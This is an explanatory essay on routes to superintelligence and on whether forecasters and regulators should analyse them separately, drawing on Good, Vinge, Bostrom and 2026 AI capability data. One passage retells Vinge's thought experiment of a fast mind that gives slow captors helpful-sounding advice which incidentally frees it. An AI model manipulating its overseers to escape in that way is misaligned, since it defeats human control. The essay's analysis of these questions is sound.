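# Routes to superintelligence and whether to analyse them separately

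## What a singularity, a superintelligence and a route are

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition leaves open what the intellect is made of. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and explicitly allowed that it might be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue.

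The definition of superintelligence includes breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators are better at arithmetic. But neither could do everything a human can.

Most writing on superintelligence is now about computers. People have also proposed copying a brain into software, selecting or editing genomes, connecting brains to machines, and organising people and machines into groups cleverer than any of their members. Forecasters and planners have to decide whether to analyse these routes together or separately, and that decision depends on older ideas about what happens once minds can build better minds.

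### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the argument that most later writing starts from. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself is short:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
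2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

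Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on step 4. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition in this step implicit. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than the last at building AI. Getting better at chess or translation does not help. This mechanism is usually called "recursive self-improvement", and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds that it requires growth in the system's capacity to improve, not just better performance at its tasks.

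*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that runs through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. It cautions that a rising share of AI work does not show that the loop sustains itself, since each cycle's gains still have to feed the next.

Ord retells a toy model of how fast such a loop could go, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AIs do all the work of making chips faster, and they run on those chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point the model gives infinite speed.

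Recent models usually express the idea as a differential equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$, where $A$ is the system's capability and $r$ measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With $r = 1$, growth is exponential. With $r$ above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord objects that these equations treat feedback as continuous, whereas a real turn of the loop (designing a chip, training a model) can take months or years. He calls the length of one turn the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so there is no mathematical singularity, however large the steps become. A singularity requires generation times that shrink so fast that infinitely many of them sum to a finite total, as Solomonoff's do. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely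 in practice, because chip factories and training runs need some minimum time. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

The loop can also die out, because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), any explosion requires self-improvement to outpace that rising difficulty. Whether it would is an open empirical question, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on it.

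Good wrote about machines, but it is useful to ask about generation time for any kind of mind. People with enhanced genomes might do better research on enhancement, but each round of enhancement that requires a new generation of children takes decades, and greater intelligence cannot shorten this by much. Those people might work on computers instead.

### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its best-known meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our existing models of the future stop working.

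The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean faster ordinary progress, but argued that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

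An analogy with evolution explains this insistence. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests designs by whether creatures live or die. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a similar jump from a greater mind, but not from better tools used by unchanged humans. He makes the same point by describing a future with no singularity, in which hardware becomes very powerful but nobody manages to automate the design work that further improvement needs. That future would look like a golden age, but progress would level off and end.

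Vinge later raised what may be the best objection, that we might have the raw hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. In comments from 2003, printed with a reprint of *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of the same essay, Vinge called this the strongest argument against a singularity. Vinge also offered a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on. Under that law, every tenfold increase in computing power would produce the same fixed improvement, and Good's loop would become very slow.

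Vinge's definition of the singularity requires only that greater-than-human minds drive progress. It does not require infinite growth, and the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) notes that the term is now commonly used even for fast growth with no mathematical singularity. The definition does not strictly require Good's loop either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. This sequence fits machines, but Vinge thought networks, brain interfaces or biology might also produce greater-than-human minds.

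### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

"Greater than human" can mean a human-like mind that runs faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, or a different and better kind of mind, which he called strong superhumanity.

Vinge's example of weak superhumanity is being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that one second for them is more than eleven days for you. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you would surely find some helpful-sounding advice to give them that would incidentally set you free. His example of strong superhumanity is what a dog lacks compared with a human. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years of doggy living is unlikely to produce any human insight, though Vinge allowed that things might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

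Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, summarises.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), imagines software that reproduces a human brain and runs at ten thousand times the speed of a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

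Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. An example would be a million copies of one AI, each checking a different part of a huge engineering design. Collective superintelligence works best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A mind that understood a field of mathematics as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog would qualify, even if it were no faster than us at what we can already do.

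Speed superintelligence matches Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence roughly matches his strong superhumanity. Collective superintelligence matches neither, and the reading-group guide suggests that it is probably not a separate way of being intelligent, since adding minds looks more like a means of being faster or better. It is also an imperfect means, because someone thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

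Bostrom also argued that the forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually do what the others can, because it could build them. For example, a fast enough human-like researcher could work out how to make a better mind. This seems right only for minds that start at or above human level, as the dog example shows. If so, which form comes first matters a great deal in the early period and much less for the eventual outcome.

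### Beating a person and beating an organisation

Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a superintelligence with the best individual brains. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their test, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They specify the year because new tools raise human ability, and people with unlimited access to them could build a superintelligence and then use it to pass the test. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also reserves the word "superintelligence"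 for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

A system can easily pass the individual test and fail the organisational one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI is somewhat better than the best human in every field and runs at ten times human speed, but exists as a single copy. In ten years it would do about 100 years' worth of top-level work, while an organisation of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years' worth. On any project that divides well among many people, the AI would get less done unless each of its working years were worth 3,000 of an expert's.

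If 30,000 copies of the same program run at once, they do 300,000 years of work in one year, leaving aside the effort of coordinating them. The AI then passes, even though its mind hasn't changed and its owner has only bought more computers. Genewein and colleagues accept this, since they say that millions of instances working in parallel could count as one ASI.

Passing the organisational test on virtually all tasks implies passing the individual one, because Genewein and colleagues let the human side use its best single member wherever that works better than a group. On particular tasks the order can reverse. The scientific community does things that no individual could, yet Bostrom denied in 1998 that it was a superintelligence, because it is not an intellect and you cannot hold a real-time conversation with it. Genewein and colleagues also rule out specialised AIs as ASIs. AlphaGo, which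 plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, and both tests demand breadth.

Two forecasters can agree about every technical fact and still give different dates for superintelligence if one is comparing it with the best individual and the other with a large organisation.

### Routes

A route is a distinct technical way of reaching superintelligence, with its own bottlenecks and its own signs of progress. Writers divide the possibilities up differently, but five routes cover most of the ground:

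- Machine intelligence is intelligence that people build as software without copying any particular brain, and today's large language models belong to it.
- Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would.
- Genetic enhancement raises cognitive ability by selecting or editing genomes.
- Brain-computer interfaces are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both, and the hope is that a brain and a computer joined closely enough would amount to one superhuman mind.
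- The collective route treats superintelligence as a property of many connected people, machines or both.

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean making existing people or groups more capable rather than building a separate mind. The term covers genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, as well as the collective route when people remain part of the network.

One route can lead to different forms of superintelligence, so a planner who knows the route knows only part of what to expect. With brain emulation, for example, a single emulation on fast hardware would be a speed superintelligence, many emulations working together would be a collective one, and researchers could presumably edit an emulation until it became something better than human.

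Analysing the routes separately may improve forecasts, because brain scanning can stall while language models advance quickly, and a single curve for "progress toward superintelligence" would hide that difference. But Vinge observed in 1993 that computers, networks and interfaces all depend on better hardware, and added in 2003 that biology does too, indirectly. If hardware is the main cause of progress on every route, five separate estimates may contain little more information than one, and treating them as independent could make the combined forecast worse.

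The other question is whether separate analysis improves governance, meaning the laws, institutions and funding decisions that societies use to steer a technology. Inspecting data centres would do nothing about a fertility clinic that selects embryos. But a rule for any system above a given level of capability might cover every route, without anyone having to identify which one produced the system.

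## Deciding which routes to list

The five routes listed above closely follow Bostrom's division. Other writers have divided the possibilities differently, mostly because they wanted a list for a different purpose.

### Three lists

In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, sorted by where the greater mind would arise. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that the people using them would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

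*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives nearly the same five paths as the list above. Its biological path is broader than genetic enhancement, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another part of the online guide to the book, calls it "biological cognition". The paths here are sorted roughly by what people start from and work on.

Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, had a narrower aim in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Eth compared three kinds of AGI to find out which technologies would bring each closer. Programmers could build "de novo" AGI from the ground up, build neuromorphic AGI by borrowing key features of the brain's architecture without copying a whole brain, or emulate a particular person's brain.

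| List | Entries | What the author sorted by | What the list omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman computers; networks with their users; intimate human-computer interfaces; biological improvement of the intellect | Where the superhuman mind appears | Brain emulation; any division within AI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI; whole brain emulation; biological cognition; brain-computer interfaces; networks and organisations | What people start from: code, a scanned brain, a living brain or a group | A separate entry for neuromorphic AI, which comes under AI |
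| Eth, 2017 | De novo AGI; neuromorphic AGI; whole brain emulation | How closely the software copies a human brain | Every route that runs through living people or groups |

Eth acknowledges that other paths exist and that dividing AGI into three types is a simplification. Simulating a generic human brain, for example, would fall between neuromorphic AGI and emulation.

An author's list can also change over time. Vinge gave five scenarios in an essay for a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, abridged in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). They included a new one, "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors together become a superhuman being. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), a set of notes for a talk, he kept Digital Gaia but dropped biology, remarking that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". He mentioned mind uploads as something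 enthusiasts had concentrated on, but still didn't list them as a path.

Bostrom used two different lists in the same year. In an article for The Conversation he discussed brain-inspired AI, AI worked out mathematically from first principles, AI found by brute computational force, brain emulation, and an indirect path on which enhanced humans build the machines. Three of those five fall under "artificial intelligence" in the book. He separated them in the article because he cared about how well the builders would understand what they had built. Working from first principles would force them to understand it, much as working out exam answers yourself does, while copying from biology or searching by brute force could succeed without that understanding. A planner worried about control would probably want this finer division. (Genewein and colleagues also describe several pathways within AI alone.)

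### Intelligence amplification

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification. Because both start from human minds, where he said "the hardest development problems have already been solved", he thought amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI.

He also thought people overlooked it because it seems mundane. Each improvement in how we find or share information makes us slightly more intelligent in effect, though its developers usually don't think of it that way. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested treating a well-networked team as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order for it, for example to keep members' expertise separate from their egos.

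This grouping combines routes that face very different obstacles. A brain implant needs surgery and electrodes, while a team needs good ways to divide work and share what its members know. Both keep people inside the system, so the grouping is much more useful for asking whether humans will still take part in superhuman thinking than for predicting when it will arrive.

Vinge also admitted that advances in AI would often have applications in amplification, "and vice versa". Better software makes the teams that use it more capable, which helps them write better software. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book, has arrows from biological enhancement and from organisations to AI and brain emulation. A commenter there asked why there was no arrow from brain-computer interfaces, since people made smarter by interfaces would presumably do better AI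 research too. There seems to be no good reason to omit that arrow.

### When two routes deserve separate treatment

Every extra entry on a list needs its own evidence and its own estimate, so it should earn its place. There are five things to check for any pair of candidates:

- Do they have different bottlenecks? In Eth's analysis, de novo AGI needs computing hardware and AI research. Neuromorphic AGI needs hardware and neuroscience. Emulation needs both of those and probably also nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that could record activity inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell. Hardware is the only major technology that all three directly require.
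- Do they have different signs of progress? The speed at which microscopes can map brain tissue is evidence about emulation, and nearly irrelevant to embryo selection.
- Do different actors work on them? Fertility clinics and AI companies have different staff, funders and motives.
- Do they lead to different minds? A good emulation would start out with a particular person's habits and values, and software written from scratch need not have anything like them.
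- Do they respond to different policy levers? A grant for neural probes would do much more for emulation than for de novo AGI.

Passing one test shouldn't be enough to count as a separate route. Two companies that train language models are different actors, but nobody would call them two routes. It seems better to ask whether the difference would change an estimate or a decision. Forecasters mostly need the tests on bottlenecks and signs of progress, while regulators care more about the tests on actors, resulting minds and levers. So it can make sense to merge two routes in a forecast and still separate them in a policy.

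### Neuromorphic AI

Neuromorphic AI has unclear borders with both ordinary AI and brain emulation. Bostrom's article in The Conversation mentioned that we already knew the brain is a neural network that learns through reinforcement and handles perception in a hierarchy. Modern machine learning uses all of these, so a loose definition would count much of current AI as neuromorphic. As for emulation, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* treats copying the brain as a matter of degree. A low-fidelity emulation might be humanlike without being a particular person, or might do some human tasks while being alien in other ways.

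Neuromorphic AGI still differs from emulation on the bottleneck test. According to Eth, it needs more conceptual understanding of the brain and less knowledge of the details. Programmers can fill gaps in the neuroscience with their own algorithms that do the same job. The resulting mind would also differ, since it would have some of the brain's architecture without a particular person's values. Bostrom and Eth both consider neuromorphic AGI the least safe of the three for this reason. Its actors and signs of progress overlap heavily with those of ordinary AI, because a useful idea from neuroscience would show up as a better program.

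For a forecast, it seems reasonable to treat neuromorphic AI as a branch of machine intelligence. This would change if AI research stalled because it lacked ideas that neuroscience could supply, since progress in neuroscience would then determine when superintelligence arrived.

Someone deciding whether to fund brain scanning needs a separate entry for neuromorphic AI. Bostrom thought that emulation efforts would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude emulation. If so, a funder who wants emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sensibly places neuromorphic AI under artificial intelligence and draws an arrow to it from emulation.

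### A person working with an AI assistant

Vinge calls this intelligence amplification. A keyboard doesn't read signals from the brain, and a definition of brain-computer interface that included it would also include a pen. This counts against the argument, made by a commenter on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, that the keyboard, the mouse and the touchscreen have already begun the transition to brain-computer interfaces.

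The pair of person and computer looks like machine intelligence on most of the tests. Its progress comes mainly from better models, the same companies build them, and a regulator would act on the same software. But unlike machine intelligence alone, the pair includes a person. In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin's picture of the computer as an extra layer of cortex that supplies processing power, while the human part supplies desires and goals. The person also limits how much the pair can do, since people can read and check only so much in a day.

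One way to decide whether a person working with an AI assistant is a separate route is to measure what the person adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher alone can solve 40 of 100 problems, an assistant alone can solve 30, and the two together can solve 65. The pair does much better than either alone, so a forecaster who tested only the assistant would badly underestimate what people can now do. If, after several upgrades, the assistant alone solves 90 and the pair solves 91, nearly all of that ability is in the software, and listing the pair as another route would count the software twice. The pair might even solve only 85, if the researcher keeps overruling good answers.

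Vinge similarly suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit human-computer teams, to encourage work on what a person could add to a strong program.

So the pair probably shouldn't be listed as a separate route to superintelligence. It matters more for spillover, where progress on one route speeds up another. As long as researchers and assistants do better together than either could alone, they can speed up work on emulation, genetics and the other routes.

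### A company staffed by AI agents

Such a company could be classed under machine intelligence because of its staff or under the collective route because of its organisation. According to Harvard's announcement of the talk *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, the economist Glen Weyl holds that the real superintelligences already surround us as religions, corporations, markets and democracies. If Weyl is right, a large company might be superintelligent before it uses any AI, and "superintelligence" would no longer refer to anything that forecasters are waiting for.

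Ordinary companies don't meet Bostrom's 1998 requirement of real-time conversation, but a company made up of thousands of agents might if the agents share records and answer through a single interface.

Commenters on *SRG 4*, the part of the reading-group guide that covers organisations, argued about a similar case. One said that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of humans with better and better weak AI. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first commenter agreed but said that the AI's abilities would do nothing without human initiative.

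Changing one thing at a time could have settled part of this. If the company does far better with the same models after a reorganisation, such as a change in how agents check one another's work, then organisation was the bottleneck, which points to the collective route. If it improves only when the owner installs a better model, the bottleneck was machine intelligence. In practice both changes would probably help, and a better model might also be better at organising.

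For forecasting, I would put the company under machine intelligence, since it cannot exist until individual agents are good enough to staff it. The forecast should then include the chance that the company becomes superintelligent before any single agent does.

The company does need separate treatment for regulation. Its owner could be any firm that rents models, rather than the laboratory that trained them. A safety test on one copy of a model may reveal little about ten thousand copies working together. A regulator might also need to limit rented computing power or decide who is liable for what the company does.

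### The objection that the categories blur

All three cases have unclear boundaries, and some people think this makes a list of routes misleading. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose essay also appears in Zorpette and Horgan's collection, expected people to merge with their machines before anyone built a standalone superhuman intelligence. He thought we were already becoming mixtures of biology and technology, and that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. On that view, a forecaster who waits to see which of five routes succeeds first could miss a mixed system that gradually passes human level. Vinge, in the same collection, expected the singularity to come as "some combination" of his scenarios.

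A list can also make the routes look independent. Bostrom argued that having several paths should make us more confident of eventually reaching superintelligence, and Vinge, in his 2010 notes, called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments for the singularity. A review of Bostrom's book at Fourmilab adds that the roads are "largely independent of one another". But a commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there aren't many paths and that they are not independent. The commenter seems right about independence, because many of the routes share hardware and contribute to one another. An extra path adds confidence only to the extent that it could succeed if the others fail.

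Overlapping categories can still guide decisions. Bostrom grants that the line between AI and other software "is not sharp", and instead distinguishes systems with a narrow range of ability from systems that can solve problems in general, which suits his purpose better. Similarly, a simulation of a generic brain may fall between the neuromorphic AI and emulation routes, but neural probes would still help emulation more than they would help software written from scratch.

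Vinge seems to have held both views. In his 2010 notes, he gave each path its own "special flavor and danger and promise" but called the developments "concurrent and interacting". In an interview with Marshall in *Time Will Tell*, he said the singularity could be separated into five trajectories "for the sake of discussion".

The objection holds against treating the list as five independent chances of success, but it is much weaker against using the list to decide what to watch or fund. Brooks's version would also apply to that second use, because a full merger would leave no separate routes to watch. So far, though, standalone software has advanced much faster than brain implants.

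### Missing routes and double counting

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives machine intelligence a 20% chance of producing superintelligence by some date and brain emulation a 5% chance. If we treat the two as independent for simplicity, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24%, but a forecaster who forgot emulation would say 20%.

Now suppose the forecaster remembers emulation but also lists "companies of AI agents" as a collective route with a 20% chance, even though that 20% is already counted under machine intelligence. The total becomes 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95), or about 39%. The double count adds 15 percentage points, while the omission removed only 4. Forgetting a large route would cause a larger error than forgetting a small one, but double counting may be especially likely to involve the largest route, because most hybrids borrow from it.

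Directly linked brains raise the same problem, because they could go under interfaces or under networks. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics about the paper *Merging Minds* describes "Collective Minds", in which people with brain-to-brain interfaces could work on complex tasks together without being in the same room. The simplest fix is to list each hybrid under one route and link it to any others it relates to, without giving it a second probability.

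Omissions are harder to notice, partly because they depend on whom you ask. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that let respondents choose several research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The first group may have been right, but a forecaster who consulted only them might never have considered emulation.

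Some routes would also be hard to detect even while they were succeeding. Vinge thought that if humanity and its networks became a superhuman being, people might still argue about whether it had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of it.

Leaving a route out also inflates the probabilities of the others when forecasters ask which will come first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right shares are 70% for machine intelligence and 10% each for emulation, genetic enhancement and the collective route. A forecaster who omits the collective route and makes the rest add up to 100% will give machine intelligence about 78%. An entry for "something else" prevents this, and Vinge's late addition of Digital Gaia is a good reason to include one. Its probability will be little more than a guess, because nobody can name the bottlenecks of an unknown route, but omitting the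 entry sets that probability to zero.

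## Assessing the machine intelligence route

To assess a route, a forecaster has to estimate how far research has come and how fast it is progressing. Machine intelligence offers much more evidence on both than the other routes do, because companies release new models every few weeks and outsiders test them. Most of that evidence is about the distance to AGI, with much less about how far superintelligence lies beyond it.

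### Where the route stands in December 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among ordinary language models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

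In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to record-setting models up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend but still just inside the expected range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but they caution that the score is "just one data point". The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the record about a week later.

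The index ranks models against one another. It does not show what score would match a human expert, let alone a superintelligence, so forecasters also have to look at how models perform on particular kinds of work.

Models have gone furthest beyond experts in mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version, but the 1,147-page written version has not been released. The Decoder's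 *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where an earlier Claude model scored below 10% in early 2026.

The Riemann proof comes close to meeting the organisational test for superintelligence, since one mathematician and an AI did what a whole profession had failed to do. But the test also requires breadth, and mathematics has an advantage over most work because a computer can check a proof. An AI can therefore discard thousands of failed attempts without anyone reading them.

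Outside mathematics the results are more uneven. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as matching most human experts on most of the thinking work people do at a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard and wrote six games for it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which the model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Yet *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* also finds that the model falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, and the article's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

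The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete online freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. That is fast progress to a level at which a human freelancer would soon run out of clients. (Fable 5 achieved it, and Fable 5.2 may do better.)

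Reliability is another weakness. On a test of financial and data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard for the model, this score would require about 91% accuracy on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625. If the model always failed the same questions, its single-attempt accuracy would be only 62.5%. An employer could work around random errors by asking several times, but that would not fix errors the model makes on every attempt.

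AI research may be the most important job for a forecaster of superintelligence to track. Anthropic grades its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic measured this from its internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to judge AI's work is itself risky.

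The share of research work that AI leads is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did the 26% it leads instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise it.

### Effective compute

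Forecasters often summarise the inputs to AI progress as "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and spending on them grows about 2.5 times. Algorithms improve about threefold, meaning that reaching a given level of performance takes a third as much computation as it did the year before. The product is

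$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

They also cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which gives a combined yearly growth factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5. Doubling one of the yearly factors makes the total after ten years about a thousand times larger (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

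The other two factors also need checking. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure already reflects both better chips and higher spending, so it should replace the product of the two factors (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75), not just the 2.5.

| Yearly growth in physical computing power | If algorithms improve 3x | If algorithms improve 6x |
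|---|---|---|
| 3.75x (Genewein and colleagues) | 11.25x | 22.5x |
| 2.5x (Bogaart and colleagues) | 7.5x | 15x |

The choice of algorithmic estimate makes the larger difference, and that estimate is also harder to check because companies keep many of their methods secret.

None of these numbers converts directly into capability, partly because of how researchers measure algorithmic progress. They choose a fixed level of performance and track how much compute a model needs to reach it, but a method that reduces the compute needed for an old ability won't necessarily make a new one possible.

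The shape of the relationship between effective compute and ability is also uncertain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability grows linearly if each further step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, but tenfold a year if ability is proportional to effective compute. The Epoch index looks more like the first case, rising about 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, or about 10 points if effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year instead of tenfold. But a point at 170 may represent more ability than a point at 130, so ability could be accelerating even if the index rises in a straight line.

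The conversion rate can also change. Growth in new computing capacity fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards, yet the index began rising more than twice as fast once reasoning models appeared. Some of this speedup may be a delayed effect of earlier growth in capacity, since companies take time to install chips and train models on them, but much of it probably came from using the same chips better.

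Whoever owns the chips has to decide whether to use them to train a larger model, let a model think for longer or run more copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Running more copies would get more work done without making any single copy more intelligent.

### Scaling, paradigm shifts and recursive improvement

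Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, recursive improvement and the formation of groups of AI agents. The last of these belongs with the collective route.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance has followed approximate power laws, in which each doubling of an input reduces a model's prediction errors by a roughly constant fraction. The main uncertainty is whether abilities will improve smoothly, suddenly or with diminishing returns as those errors shrink. Companies may also run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but naively training a model on its own output can make it worse, so developers need simulations or searches that produce better output than the model's first attempt.

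Genewein and colleagues argue that scaling might suffice even if individual systems stayed at human level, because billions of them running at great speed would together amount to superintelligence. If so, this route depends on how long scaling can last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, puts the AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. If that investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $29 trillion after five years, close to the annual output of the United States. Spending growth will probably have to slow well before then. With flat spending, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, or ninefold on the higher one.

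A paradigm shift would replace the current method, in which developers train a large network mostly to predict text, tune it, and then freeze it before release. Adding better memory or letting the network keep learning after release would only modify this method. A shift might involve chips that imitate the brain's spiking neurons, or systems that learn mainly by acting.

One reason a shift might be necessary is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but all of it from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Today's models inherit concepts such as force from people who formed them by observing the world. The Riemann proof weakens this argument somewhat, since it goes beyond anything people had managed. But people had already stated the problem,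 and solving it doesn't require forming new concepts from raw observations.

Hardly anyone can predict paradigm shifts. Researchers will probably look hardest for a new paradigm when the current one stalls, so the date of a shift depends partly on when scaling fails.

AI can improve recursively in several ways. It can write better code and design better chips for its successors, and produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for them to learn from. Groups of agents can also specialise, and use the resources they save to support more agents. The main uncertainty is whether progress accelerates explosively, tapers off or follows a path in between.

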